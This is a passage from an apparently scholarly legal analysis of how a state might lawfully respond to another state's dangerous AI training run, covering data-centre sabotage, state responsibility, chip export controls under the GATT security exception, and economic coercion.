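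The Commission gave two examples of such indirect harm. If an injured state suspends the wrongdoer's transit rights, other countries that relied on the route may lose trade, but they cannot complain unless the injured state had promised them the route would stay open. Likewise, when a state suspends a trade agreement, companies may lose business or even go bankrupt without anyone breaching an obligation to their home states.

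The other customers in the data centre are in a similar position to those companies. They lose $19.2 million in the ten-day stoppage, but the loss alone does not show that A owed their governments anything. C's position differs because A has entered a network on C's territory, which may be a breach even if C loses nothing.

A should be careful about calling the customers' losses incidental. Dias notes that an effect may be too unforeseeable or remote for the acting state to have caused it in law, but A knows that 40,000 of the chips serve other people. If A could stop only the laboratory's 60,000 chips, the loss would fall from $48 million to $28.8 million and the other customers would lose nothing. If A had this option but still shut down the whole building, it could hardly say it had tried to limit the harm.

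### What necessity can ask of an innocent state

A plea of necessity could reach C, but only if the operation did not seriously impair any of C's essential interests.

A could probably meet this condition if the other customers were ordinary businesses, since most countries could tolerate ten days without that computing, but probably not if C's hospitals, payment systems or tax offices depend on the centre. Such dependence could extend across a whole country. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If C had organised its public services that way, a ten-day stoppage might do the kind of harm that Article 25 rules out.

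A country whose companies only rent chips in C may not count individually, because A may owe it no obligation that the operation breaks. But if A disabled a dozen countries' health records at once, their governments could argue that the damage concerned the whole international community.

### When the host state is at fault

C's failure to act would matter most if it made C a wrongdoer too, because A could then direct a countermeasure at C and suspend its own duty to respect C's sovereignty.

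A could most easily argue that C had breached its duty if B's military hackers were attacking A's tax ministry from computers in C's data centre. The duty in the Corfu Channel judgment depends on knowledge, and C might not know about the hackers at first. But once A gave C convincing evidence and C could stop the attacks with a simple order, refusing would look like a breach, at least to governments that accept a binding duty of care in cyberspace.

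This argument is much harder to apply to the training run, because no rule clearly forbids the run and the duty to prevent cross-border harm may not cover AI. Even if that duty covers AI, C could answer many complaints by sending inspectors.

If C did breach its duty, A's response would have to meet the usual conditions for countermeasures. A ten-day stoppage might pressure C to inspect the run if C knew the reason for it, but silent corruption could not.

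A could also take the simpler route of asking for C's consent. If C validly agreed to the operation, A would not violate C's sovereignty as long as it stayed within the limits of that agreement. But C could not waive the rights of B or of the customers' governments, and the owner of the data centre might sue C for helping to shut it down.

### Spillover in the Gulf and from NotPetya

The Gulf strikes of March 2026 show how the failure of a shared data centre can harm outsiders. On 1 March Iran targeted two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Moffet and Travers note in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that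 some banks in the UAE reported outages.

The damage lasted much longer than ten days. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September AWS said it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

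These strikes were acts in an armed conflict, so different rules govern them and they are not a precedent for peacetime sabotage. Those rules allow a strike on a data centre only if the centre is a military objective and the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Moffet and Travers think the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. Iran said the centres supported enemy military and intelligence work, but UNIDIR found no public information that could settle whether they did. The strikes do show, however, how widely the effects of a failure at a few sites can spread.

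Accidents can have similar effects. A 2021 fire at a data centre in Strasbourg, France, took more than 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Moffet and Travers. A's stoppage should be milder than either event because it leaves the equipment and data intact. Customers with copies elsewhere could recover quickly if they found spare chips, but the head of an AWS partner company told Haranas that computing capacity is scarce. Those who found none might miss deadlines and lose contracts worth far more than the rent they pay for computing.

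The NotPetya malware of June 2017 better illustrates the harm from an operation that spreads. It began in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used, and destroyed data while posing as ransomware. Within hours it had reached companies around the world. The Danish shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the American drug maker Merck lost several hundred million dollars. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion, about 200 times the direct loss from A's stoppage.

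In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military for the attack. Russia denied responsibility. Britain said the attack showed disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty and complained about the cost to organisations across Europe, but it did not say Russia had broken an obligation to Britain. American prosecutors later charged six Russian officers, and the European Union imposed sanctions on their unit. No government is publicly known to have brought an international claim for the losses. That might somewhat reassure A, but the affected governments still had other ways to respond.

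### What C could claim

C has the clearest claim, but it would have to prove that A carried out the operation and that the operation breached C's sovereignty. The second point depends on how much harm the law requires for a breach. C can at least search the building and question the operator, so it has better access to the evidence than B or the customers' governments.

A large payment is less likely than a finding that A acted unlawfully. In the Corfu Channel case, the court declared that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty and treated that declaration as sufficient satisfaction. In 2018 the court awarded Costa Rica about $379,000 of the $6.7 million it had claimed for environmental damage and related expenses after Nicaragua dug channels on Costa Rican territory.

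C could seek compensation for its own losses and those of its nationals, but foreign customers would normally have to rely on their own governments. After French agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior*, France's payment to New Zealand did not settle every claim. France also compensated the family of the photographer who died, and in 1987 arbitrators awarded Greenpeace about $8.1 million.

C might not get its case heard by the International Court of Justice, which can rule only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. But A's breach would entitle C to take countermeasures against A, and A would then have a new dispute with a country it never wanted to involve.

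### Why customers depend on their governments

A customer cannot sue A at the International Court of Justice, which hears only cases between states. It could sue in a national court, but foreign states usually have immunity for government acts such as intelligence operations. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed an American resident's suit against Ethiopia over spyware because the wrong had not occurred entirely in the United States. In 2024 the English Court of Appeal allowed a spyware claim against Bahrain to proceed, but that claim concerned psychiatric injury, whereas A's victims would have lost only computing time.

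The customer's government could take up the claim through diplomatic protection, by which a state seeks redress for an injury that another state's wrongful act has caused to one of its nationals. It would have to prove that the customer was its national and that A had breached an obligation owed to it. The customer must normally exhaust the remedies in A's courts first. The Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection make an exception if the victim had no relevant connection with the responsible state, which would help a customer that has never done business in A.

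The obligation is the hardest part to prove. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim because harm to the shareholders' interests did not mean Spain had infringed their rights. Customers who rent chips from the data centre face a similar difficulty. Their contracts are with the operator, and A never promised their governments that the service would continue.

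A customer's government would have a stronger claim if the stoppage disabled computers or public services on its own territory. If its tax ministry rented some of the chips, it could bring a claim in its own right for interference with a governmental function. Governments do keep important systems abroad. Estonia, for instance, stores backups of government data in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement between the two countries. Such an agreement does not bind A, but it makes it hard for A to treat the data as ordinary customer data.

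A government can decline to take up even a good claim. Customers are more likely to recover money from the operator or an insurer, but cloud contracts often limit compensation to a credit on future bills, and insurers may rely on exclusions for war. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that such an exclusion did not let insurers refuse Merck's NotPetya claim, but the outcome of other claims will depend on the wording of each policy.

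### Claims under investment treaties

Many investment treaties let a foreign company bring its own claim against the state where it invested. If a company from State D owns the data centre in C, its natural claim would be against C, because C hosts the investment, even though A caused the damage.

The owner could argue that C had failed to give the data centre the "full protection and security" that many treaties promise. This standard usually requires reasonable care, and some tribunals limit it to physical protection. In 1990 a tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to pay a Hong Kong company $460,000 after a military operation against rebels destroyed a shrimp farm in which the company had invested. Sri Lanka had failed to take reasonable precautions, although it had not guaranteed the farm's safety. The data centre's owner would have to identify a similar failure by C, such as ignoring a specific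 warning.

A itself is less exposed to investment claims, because investment treaties generally cover only investments on the respondent's own territory. Tribunals have treated Crimea as Russian territory for this purpose because Russia controlled it, but breaking into one network gives A no comparable control over C. The other customers face a further obstacle, because a short rental of computing time may not count as an investment.

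A would face claims directly from investors if it acted at home, for instance by seizing a subsidiary the laboratory owned there. Tribunals disagree about whether a countermeasure against B would be a defence to such claims. When American investors challenged Mexico's tax on soft drinks made with certain sweeteners, Mexico argued that the tax was a countermeasure against the United States. The Archer Daniels Midland tribunal decided in 2007 that this defence was possible in principle, but that Mexico had not met its conditions. The Corn Products tribunal rejected the defence in 2008 because it thought the investors had rights of their own.

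### Who could claim for the ten-day stoppage

The other customers' $19.2 million loss averages $1.6 million for each of the dozen countries. A government might well decide that this is too little to justify an expensive dispute with A.

The table assumes that A owes no special treaty obligations to the customers' governments.

| Claimant and opponent | Possible loss | What the claimant must prove | If A has a valid countermeasure against B |
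|---|---|---|---|
| B against A, for the laboratory | $28.8 million | Breach of an obligation owed to B | Claim fails |
| C against A | Its own costs, plus the violation itself | A's responsibility and a breach of sovereignty | Claim survives |
| Customers' states against A | $19.2 million in total | Nationality and a breach of an obligation owed to each state | Any valid claim survives |
| Data centre's owner against C | Up to $48 million if it refunds all the rent | An investment covered by a treaty and C's failure to take reasonable care | No direct effect |

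These losses overlap, so the claimants could not recover all of them. If the owner refunded the rent, the $48 million loss would move from the laboratory and the other customers to the owner. D might then take up this single large claim against A, whereas a dozen governments would have ignored small ones. D would still have to show that A had breached an obligation to it, perhaps by unlawfully interfering with its company's property.

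Necessity would change these results. If A satisfied Article 25 towards C and every other state whose rights it had breached, the operation would not be wrongful towards them, though they might still seek compensation for material loss. The owner could still claim against C, because A's plea cannot excuse C's own failure to take care.

### If the corruption spreads

The silent corruption does not harm the other customers as long as it stays inside the laboratory's run. The whole $86.4 million loss then falls on a company from B, so a valid countermeasure would be a defence to the financial claims. C could still complain about the intrusion.

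This advantage disappears if the fault reaches shared software or data. If the fault spoiled all of the other customers' work for the same 30 days, they would lose $57.6 million, three times their loss from the stoppage, and the total would rise to $144 million. They would lose more from the corruption than from the stoppage if the fault spoiled more than a third of their computing in that period.

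Cloud customers might not know that sabotage has made their results wrong. They would notice if a data centre stopped, and those with backups could move their work. But they have no reason to move if the service seems to be working, and they may already have passed the wrong results on to others.

If the engineers missed the fault and the laboratory released the model, the fault could also affect companies around the world that built products on the model but had never rented chips in C. Their governments would struggle to prove that A had breached an obligation owed to them, and A would have no practical way to find everyone affected or limit the damage.

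## Chip export controls and the security exception in trade law

State A's third option is to stop selling chips, which it could do openly and without entering anyone's network. If the refusal broke no obligation, it would be retorsion and would need no excuse. But most countries have made trade commitments to each other, and some of these cover exports.

### How a treaty can make retorsion unlawful

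Most retorsion is ordinary diplomacy. State A could expel some of State B's diplomats without giving a reason, refuse visas to B's AI researchers, end joint research programmes or decline to sell B something. In December 2016, the United States expelled 35 Russian officials over interference in its presidential election. Kurosaki lists sanctions and expulsions as lawful but often inadequate responses. Calling them lawful is safe for expulsions but less so for sanctions, because governments also use that word for asset freezes, which can violate an investment treaty or another state's immunity.

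Any of these measures becomes unlawful if the state has promised not to take it. The United States can turn away almost any foreign official, but its 1947 agreement with the United Nations requires it to let delegates reach the UN's headquarters in New York. In 1985 the United States imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua, and the International Court of Justice held that the embargo violated a friendship treaty the two countries had signed in 1956.

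The same measure can therefore be retorsion against one country and a breach against another. US chip controls apply to more than 20 countries under arms embargoes, including North Korea, Cuba and China. North Korea does not belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), so refusing it chips breaks no WTO rule. Cuba and China are members, so the United States needs to justify the controls on them under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods.

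### American chip controls since 2022

The current controls began on 7 October 2022. The first rule covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issues export licences. Nvidia then designed chips for China that fell just below the limits, and in October 2023 the bureau revised the limits to cover them. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the controls on chipmaking tools in December of that year. Under a foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad if their makers used certain American technology.

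In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. It also added a control on the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was to take effect. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* shows that the bureau only promised a repeal and told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The formal repeal came 18 months later, though people often date it to the May announcement. Until then, exporters had to work out which requirements still applied. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that companies headquartered in China still needed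 licences wherever they operated, because that requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) noted that chips made abroad would presumably incur a 25% tariff when they entered the United States for that test. The government thus stood to earn money from sales it had previously refused on security grounds.

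Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the bureau approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to congressional records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent alone received permission for 150,000, two and a half times as many as the laboratory in the invented case rents. It is less clear how many arrived. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Nvidia gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval.

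The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with chips that never enter China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies using foreign data centres to get round the existing controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

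- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country.
- Exporters also need licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying customers that have American headquarters.
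- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, is formally gone.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing speed. About 760 H200s would reach that level. If the laboratory's 60,000 chips in State C were H200s, they would exceed it nearly 80 times over, so such a rule would fit the invented case almost exactly. The American rule gives data centres that already serve such customers 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". If A copied it, the chip cut-off would be more immediate than it first appears, because the owner of C's data centre might evict the laboratory to protect its own supply of chips. But a 90-day run that had already started would still finish within the grace period.

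### China's controls on critical minerals

China has built a similar system around materials that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In December 2024, the day after Washington announced its new controls on chipmaking tools, Beijing banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users and said it would in principle refuse to sell gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to anyone in the United States. Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the broader ban is suspended until 27 January 2027. The military ban remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

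Controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, follow a similar pattern. China introduced licences for some of them in April 2025. That October it greatly widened the controls and extended them to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States claims authority over foreign-made chips. It paused the October controls after a summit between Xi Jinping and Trump, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the pause now runs to 10 January 2027. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) adds that exporters still need the April 2025 licences for seven elements, including the dysprosium and terbium used in the magnets of missiles and electric cars.

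In 2014 the WTO ruled against China's export duties and quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, which China had defended mainly as conservation measures. China now relies on export licences, which it justifies on national security grounds. The WTO has found that defence much harder to deal with.

### Why refusing to sell can break trade law

Two of the GATT's basic rules apply to exports as well as imports. Article XI forbids bans and restrictions on exports to other members, other than taxes and duties, and it specifically mentions export licences. A licence requirement is allowed if officials grant the licence automatically, but it is normally a restriction if they may refuse at their discretion, and plainly one if they presume refusal. Under Article I, a member that gives one country an advantage in its export rules must give all other members the same advantage for similar goods.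 A state that allows exports of a chip to Japan freely but requires a licence for China breaches Article I unless an exception applies.

A could not avoid Article XI by privately pressing its chipmakers not to export. In the 1980s Japan discouraged its companies from exporting semiconductors below cost, mostly through monitoring and official guidance rather than a binding ban. The European Community complained, and in 1988 a GATT panel found that this pressure was still an export restriction.

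The laboratory's chips are in C, so the goods A refuses to sell would go to C, and C would have the more obvious complaint. B could probably bring a case as well, because WTO members have wide discretion over when to sue. But B's company is renting a service from a data centre abroad, and the GATT covers only goods.

A might defend itself under Article XX, which allows measures necessary to protect human life or health. This argument is plausible if B's model could kill millions of people. But Article XX also forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. A trains similar models itself and presumably sells chips to other laboratories that do, so it would have to explain why only B's model endangers life. A's lawyers would probably turn to the security exception instead.

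### What Article XXI allows

Article XXI provides that nothing in the GATT prevents a member from taking certain security measures. A measure that qualifies does not breach the GATT, so it needs no excuse. The treaty clause in Continental Casualty similarly meant that Argentina needed no excuse for most of its emergency measures. A qualifying chip cut-off would therefore be lawful, like any other retorsion.

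The relevant part, paragraph (b), covers action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The word "considers" leaves much of the judgment to the member, but three subparagraphs follow:

1. The first covers action relating to fissionable materials, from which nuclear weapons are made.
2. The second covers the arms trade, and trade in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
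3. The third covers action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The United States maintains that the word "considers" governs the whole exception, including the list. On that reading, a member that invokes the exception decides for itself whether it applies, and a panel can only record that the member has invoked it. The United States does accept that the injured member might seek some compensation for lost trade.

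A 1949 dispute much like the present one supports this view. Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing discriminated against it, and the United States replied that its controls covered goods with military uses. Britain's delegate said that every country must be the judge in the last resort of its own security, though he also warned members not to undermine the agreement. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. The vote is useful evidence of how governments read Article XXI when it was new, but it was a political vote in the first years of the Cold War, and nobody had to explain what the subparagraphs were for.

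If each member could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, there would have been little point in requiring one in the text. An American negotiator also said in 1947 that the exception must not be so broad that countries could use security as a cover for commercial measures. It is hard to see what would prevent this if no one could check a member's claim that an emergency existed.

### How panels have read the exception

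No WTO panel ruled on the question until 2019. Russia and Ukraine had been in open conflict since 2014, and in 2016 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained, Russia invoked the emergency clause and said the panel had no power to examine its use of the clause. The United States supported Russia on that point.

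The panel in Russia – Traffic in Transit disagreed with Russia about its power to review the measures but decided in Russia's favor. It held that a panel must judge objectively whether a war or emergency exists. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes are not enough. Essential security interests concern a state's basic functions, such as protecting its territory and people from outside threats. A member may define its own interests in good faith, but its measures must be a plausible way to protect them. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the member must explain which interests it is protecting.

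The panel also said it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency. A state that helped cause a crisis can therefore still use the exception, whereas its contribution might well defeat a plea of necessity.

The next panel showed that a government can fail the plausibility test. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar in June 2017. Qatar complained that a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ was stealing programmes from its sports network, beIN, and that Saudi Arabia would not prosecute. The WTO's intellectual property agreement contains the same emergency clause, and in Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights (2020) the panel accepted that the break in relations was an emergency. It excused the measures that stopped beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, because they were part of ending contact with Qatar. It did not excuse the failure to prosecute, because letting pirates operate did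 nothing for Saudi security and also harmed rights holders from other countries.

The United States lost five cases in December 2022. Four concerned its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, which it had justified by a worldwide glut that threatened its own producers. The panels found that the glut was not an emergency in relations between states. The fifth concerned a requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China", which the United States imposed after China tightened its control over the territory. The panel accepted that the United States had serious concerns. But it said that an emergency requires a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations, and found none because trade and cooperation were continuing in many areas.

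| Dispute | Claimed emergency | Finding | What happened to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia – Traffic in Transit, 2019 | Conflict with Ukraine | Emergency; measures covered | Adopted |
| Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights, 2020 | Break in relations with Qatar | Emergency; failure to prosecute not covered | Appealed; dispute ended in 2022 |
| US steel and aluminium (four cases), 2022 | Worldwide glut of metal | No emergency | Appealed; not adopted |
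| US origin marking, 2022 | Events in Hong Kong | No emergency | Appealed; not adopted |

"Near-breakdown" sounds stricter than the 2019 report's "heightened tension or crisis". Panels do not have to follow each other, so a later one might apply either standard. But all the panels have agreed that the member invoking the exception is not the final judge of whether there is an emergency.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

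A panel's report becomes binding when the WTO's members adopt it, which happens almost automatically unless one side appeals. Members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has lacked the three judges it needs to hear a case since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A losing government can therefore appeal and leave the case pending indefinitely. The United States did this with all five of the 2022 rulings, so the 2019 report is the only one in the table that members have adopted.

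Some members, including China and the European Union, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals between themselves while the Appellate Body cannot hear cases. The United States has not joined them. Whether A could block a ruling would therefore depend on whether it had accepted the arbitration arrangement.

China's case against the American chip controls, known as DS615, has not produced a ruling. China requested consultations on 12 December 2022 over chips, supercomputer items and chipmaking equipment, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). It accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security (Kanth, 2022, *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*). When Taiwan asked to join the talks the following month, USTR said that its reply did not affect its position that the WTO cannot review matters of national security.

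Consultations are only the first step in a dispute, and nearly four years later China appears never to have asked for a panel. It would have little to gain from one. If China won, the United States could appeal, and the ruling would not bind anyone. Winning would also help narrow an exception that China now needs to defend its own mineral export controls, while losing would give the American controls a legitimacy they currently lack. The United States has the same reasons not to bring a case over China's gallium controls.

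### Which clause fits AI chips

The clause on military supply fits better, at least for some customers. It covers "other goods" as well as arms, and the word "indirectly" extends it beyond sales to a defence ministry. Negotiators in the 1940s discussed whether a country could refuse to export iron ore that an ordinary smelter would turn into metal for military use. The answer was that it could, if it was satisfied that the transaction's purpose was to supply a military establishment "immediately or ultimately". A chip used to train a targeting model for an army is no further removed from military use than the ore.

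The word "purpose" limits this argument, however. Almost any useful product eventually reaches some army, and if that were enough, a state could stop exporting trucks, wheat or office software whenever it liked. A would need some reason to think that this laboratory was working for B's armed forces or would hand the model to them, and in the invented case the laboratory is a private company. Everyone might expect a sufficiently capable model to end up in military use, but the clause covers sales made for a military purpose, not all sales of products that could have a military use. No adopted report has interpreted the clause, so A could still argue for the wider reading.

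American practice provides evidence for both sides. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approved shipments included some to companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms. A company's presence on that list would support refusing it chips under the military clause. But it is awkward to argue that a refusal is essential to security after licensing large sales to the same companies, even if some were listed only after their licences were approved. The United States could reply that the H200 is an older design and that it withheld its best chips. This is a reasonable defence of selling some chips and refusing others, but it does less to explain the tariff, which makes the policy look partly commercial.

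A ban on sales to a whole country has to be justified under the emergency clause. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the reporter Derek Johnson (2026) quotes the November rule's stated aim of undermining the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. A rule with that aim covers every such company, whether or not it has military customers. But in late 2026 Washington and Beijing have a trade truce, hold regular summits and are negotiating a lasting deal. Their relations are far from a breakdown, so the clause would probably not apply under the 2022 rulings. The United States would have a better chance under the standard of "heightened tension or crisis", particularly if it can point to military confrontation or serious hacking of its infrastructure.

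Fear of the technology alone would not be enough for A either, because the clause requires an emergency in relations between states. A dangerous laboratory experiment is not such an emergency, just as a glut of steel was not. If B openly announced a bid for superintelligence and its neighbours began mobilising, that might well qualify.

Once A satisfied either clause, it could meet the rest of the test fairly easily. Protecting its population from a hostile or uncontrolled AI is clearly an essential security interest. A would have to state its concern in good faith and show that withholding chips was a plausible response. It would not have to prove that disaster was certain or that a chip cut-off was the only way to prevent it. Expert estimates that put the risk anywhere from 1% to 20% would therefore help A much more here than in a plea of necessity.

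### Whether the chip cut-off is retorsion

If neither B nor C belongs to the WTO or has another trade treaty with A, the cut-off is retorsion. It is also retorsion in substance if they are members but A refuses chips only to customers with real military links, because under the security exception A would have broken no trade rule. A very severe cut-off might still raise the separate question of coercion.

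It is unresolved whether A may lawfully ban all chips for B, or for any data centre that serves B's companies. The American view is that such a ban is lawful once A invokes its security, while the panels' view implies that it is probably a breach unless relations have reached a crisis. The panels' reading fits the text better, and A's lawyers should not advise that a general ban is safe just because nobody can enforce a ruling against it. They should also expect B to use the American argument in return, as China has in effect done with its minerals.

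A could try to excuse the ban's breach of trade law by calling the ban a countermeasure, for instance against the hacking of its tax ministry. The ban would fit the law of countermeasures much better than sabotage does, because B would know about the pressure and A could lift it in a day. But this defence would not excuse a breach of C's rights, and a WTO panel might refuse to consider it. Mexico once defended its soft drinks tax as a way of making the United States honour another trade agreement. The Appellate Body rejected that defence in 2006, partly because accepting it would have required WTO judges to decide disputes under other treaties.

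A also risks less with export controls than with sabotage if its legal defense fails. A state that loses at the WTO normally has to withdraw the measure, and if it refuses, the winner may impose trade restrictions in return. WTO rulings do not usually award compensation for trade already lost. If A stopped selling chips for a year and then lost, it would probably owe nothing for that year, whereas it would owe $86.4 million for 30 days of unlawful corruption. The option of export controls also weakens a plea of necessity for the sabotage, at least if A has not tried them first.

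## When economic pressure becomes unlawful intervention

A chip cut-off that breaks no trade rule might still be unlawful because of State A's purpose. The ban on intervention protects certain decisions that belong to State B, and State A could try to force one of them with measures that would be lawful on their own. Governments have long disagreed about whether economic pressure can break the ban. The disagreement is harder to resolve because, as *On Coercion in International Law* (2019) points out, neither judges nor scholars have settled what coercion means.

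### Aid, sugar and an embargo

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) dealt with the question most directly in its 1986 *Military and Paramilitary Activities* judgment, known as the Nicaragua case. Between 1981 and 1985 the United States ended its aid to Nicaragua, cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and finally stopped all trade. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these measures were not unlawful in themselves, but argued that together they amounted to a systematic violation of the ban on intervention.

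The court rejected this in a single sentence and gave no reasons. It did hold, by 12 votes to 3 according to the ICJ's official summary, that the embargo broke the 1956 friendship treaty. In that part of the judgment, it said a state need not keep trading with another longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it. This is A's best authority, because if the United States did not have to buy Nicaragua's sugar, A presumably does not have to sell chips to B.

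The judgment also suggests that a political purpose does not make economic pressure unlawful. In April 1985 President Reagan told Congress that American policy had consistently sought to change the Nicaraguan government's policy and behaviour. The court found that the United States had meant to coerce Nicaragua by supporting armed rebels, and held that this support was unlawful intervention. It did not condemn the economic measures under the same rule, although it knew what the United States was trying to achieve.

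The court limited its finding to the kind of economic action Nicaragua had complained of, so harsher measures might still count as unlawful intervention. Milanovic (2023), in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, thinks the court's position most likely reflected the open disagreement among states about economic coercion. If so, the finding is weaker authority than if the court had explained why an embargo does not coerce.

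### What the General Assembly has said

The main text on the other side is the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (1970), adopted without a vote. It bars states from using economic or political measures to coerce another state into subordinating its sovereign rights and to secure advantages from it. In the Nicaragua case, the court drew on the Declaration to describe the ban on intervention, yet it found that a complete trade embargo did not breach that ban. The Declaration and this finding are compatible only if some heavy economic pressure does not count as coercion.

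Developing countries have tried to close that gap with further resolutions. According to a UN record, Iraq, on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, sponsored the 2025 resolution on economic coercion of developing countries. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* reports that it passed that December by 127 votes to 14, with 38 abstentions. The resolution urges governments to eliminate unilateral economic measures that UN bodies have not authorised or that are inconsistent with international law. Earlier that year, according to another UN release, the Assembly voted 116 to 51, with 6 abstentions, to make 4 December the International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures.

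These resolutions are not binding, and the votes show that the states most likely to use sanctions do not accept the rule. Milanovic notes that Western governments have generally opposed such texts. Many states regularly impose sanctions and say they are lawful, which he thinks would seem to rule out a customary ban on economic pressure as such. But he doubts that this result fits any principled understanding of coercion.

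### Two complaints from October 2026

The UN General Assembly considers Cuba's complaint about the American embargo every year. Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026) reports that the latest resolution passed on 28 October by 130 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. A year earlier the vote was 165 to 7, with 12 abstentions. The resolution relies on the principles of non-interference and freedom of trade, and objects to the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, which affects companies in other countries.

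The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, replied that "there is no blockade". He pointed to more than $876 million of American exports to Cuba in the first eight months of 2026 and blamed the island's troubles on its own government. Cuba's foreign minister said the embargo had cost more than $22.9 million since the debate opened the day before. Waltz was mainly disputing how much harm the embargo does. That would be a good answer to a claim that the pressure is too severe, but not to a claim that any pressure meant to change Cuba's government is unlawful.

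The lost votes are poor evidence that governments have changed their minds about the law. According to Global Issues, the resolution received the most votes, 191, in 2015 and 2017, when relations between Washington and Havana had recently improved. It lost support in 2026, while an American fuel embargo was making life in Cuba harder. When governments vote, they probably consider their relations with Washington as well as what they think the law requires.

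On 1 October, China made a broader complaint in a joint statement with Russia, Iran and 25 other countries. Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026) reports that the statement called these measures unlawful and told "a few Western countries" to lift them. The statement objected to tariffs as well as secondary sanctions, which penalise outsiders for dealing with the target. At the time, China was itself refusing to export dual-use goods to American military users. China could defend its controls on national security grounds, but Washington defends its chip export controls the same way.

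### When the EU treats pressure as unlawful

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument (2023) is a regulation for responding to countries that use trade or investment measures to change a decision by the EU or one of its members. In its preamble, the EU accepts that the 1970 Declaration's sentence on economic coercion reflects customary law. This is significant because most resistance to a rule on economic coercion has come from Western governments.

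According to the preamble, economic pressure is unlawful if it reaches a certain threshold and seeks to make the target do something that it has no legal duty to do and that falls within its sovereignty. The threshold depends on the aims and means of the pressure, and the EU gives no figure for it. Officials have to consider how intense, broad and lasting the pressure is, whether it belongs to a pattern, and how far it encroaches on the target's sovereignty. They also consider whether the country applying the pressure has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and whether it seriously tried to settle the matter first.

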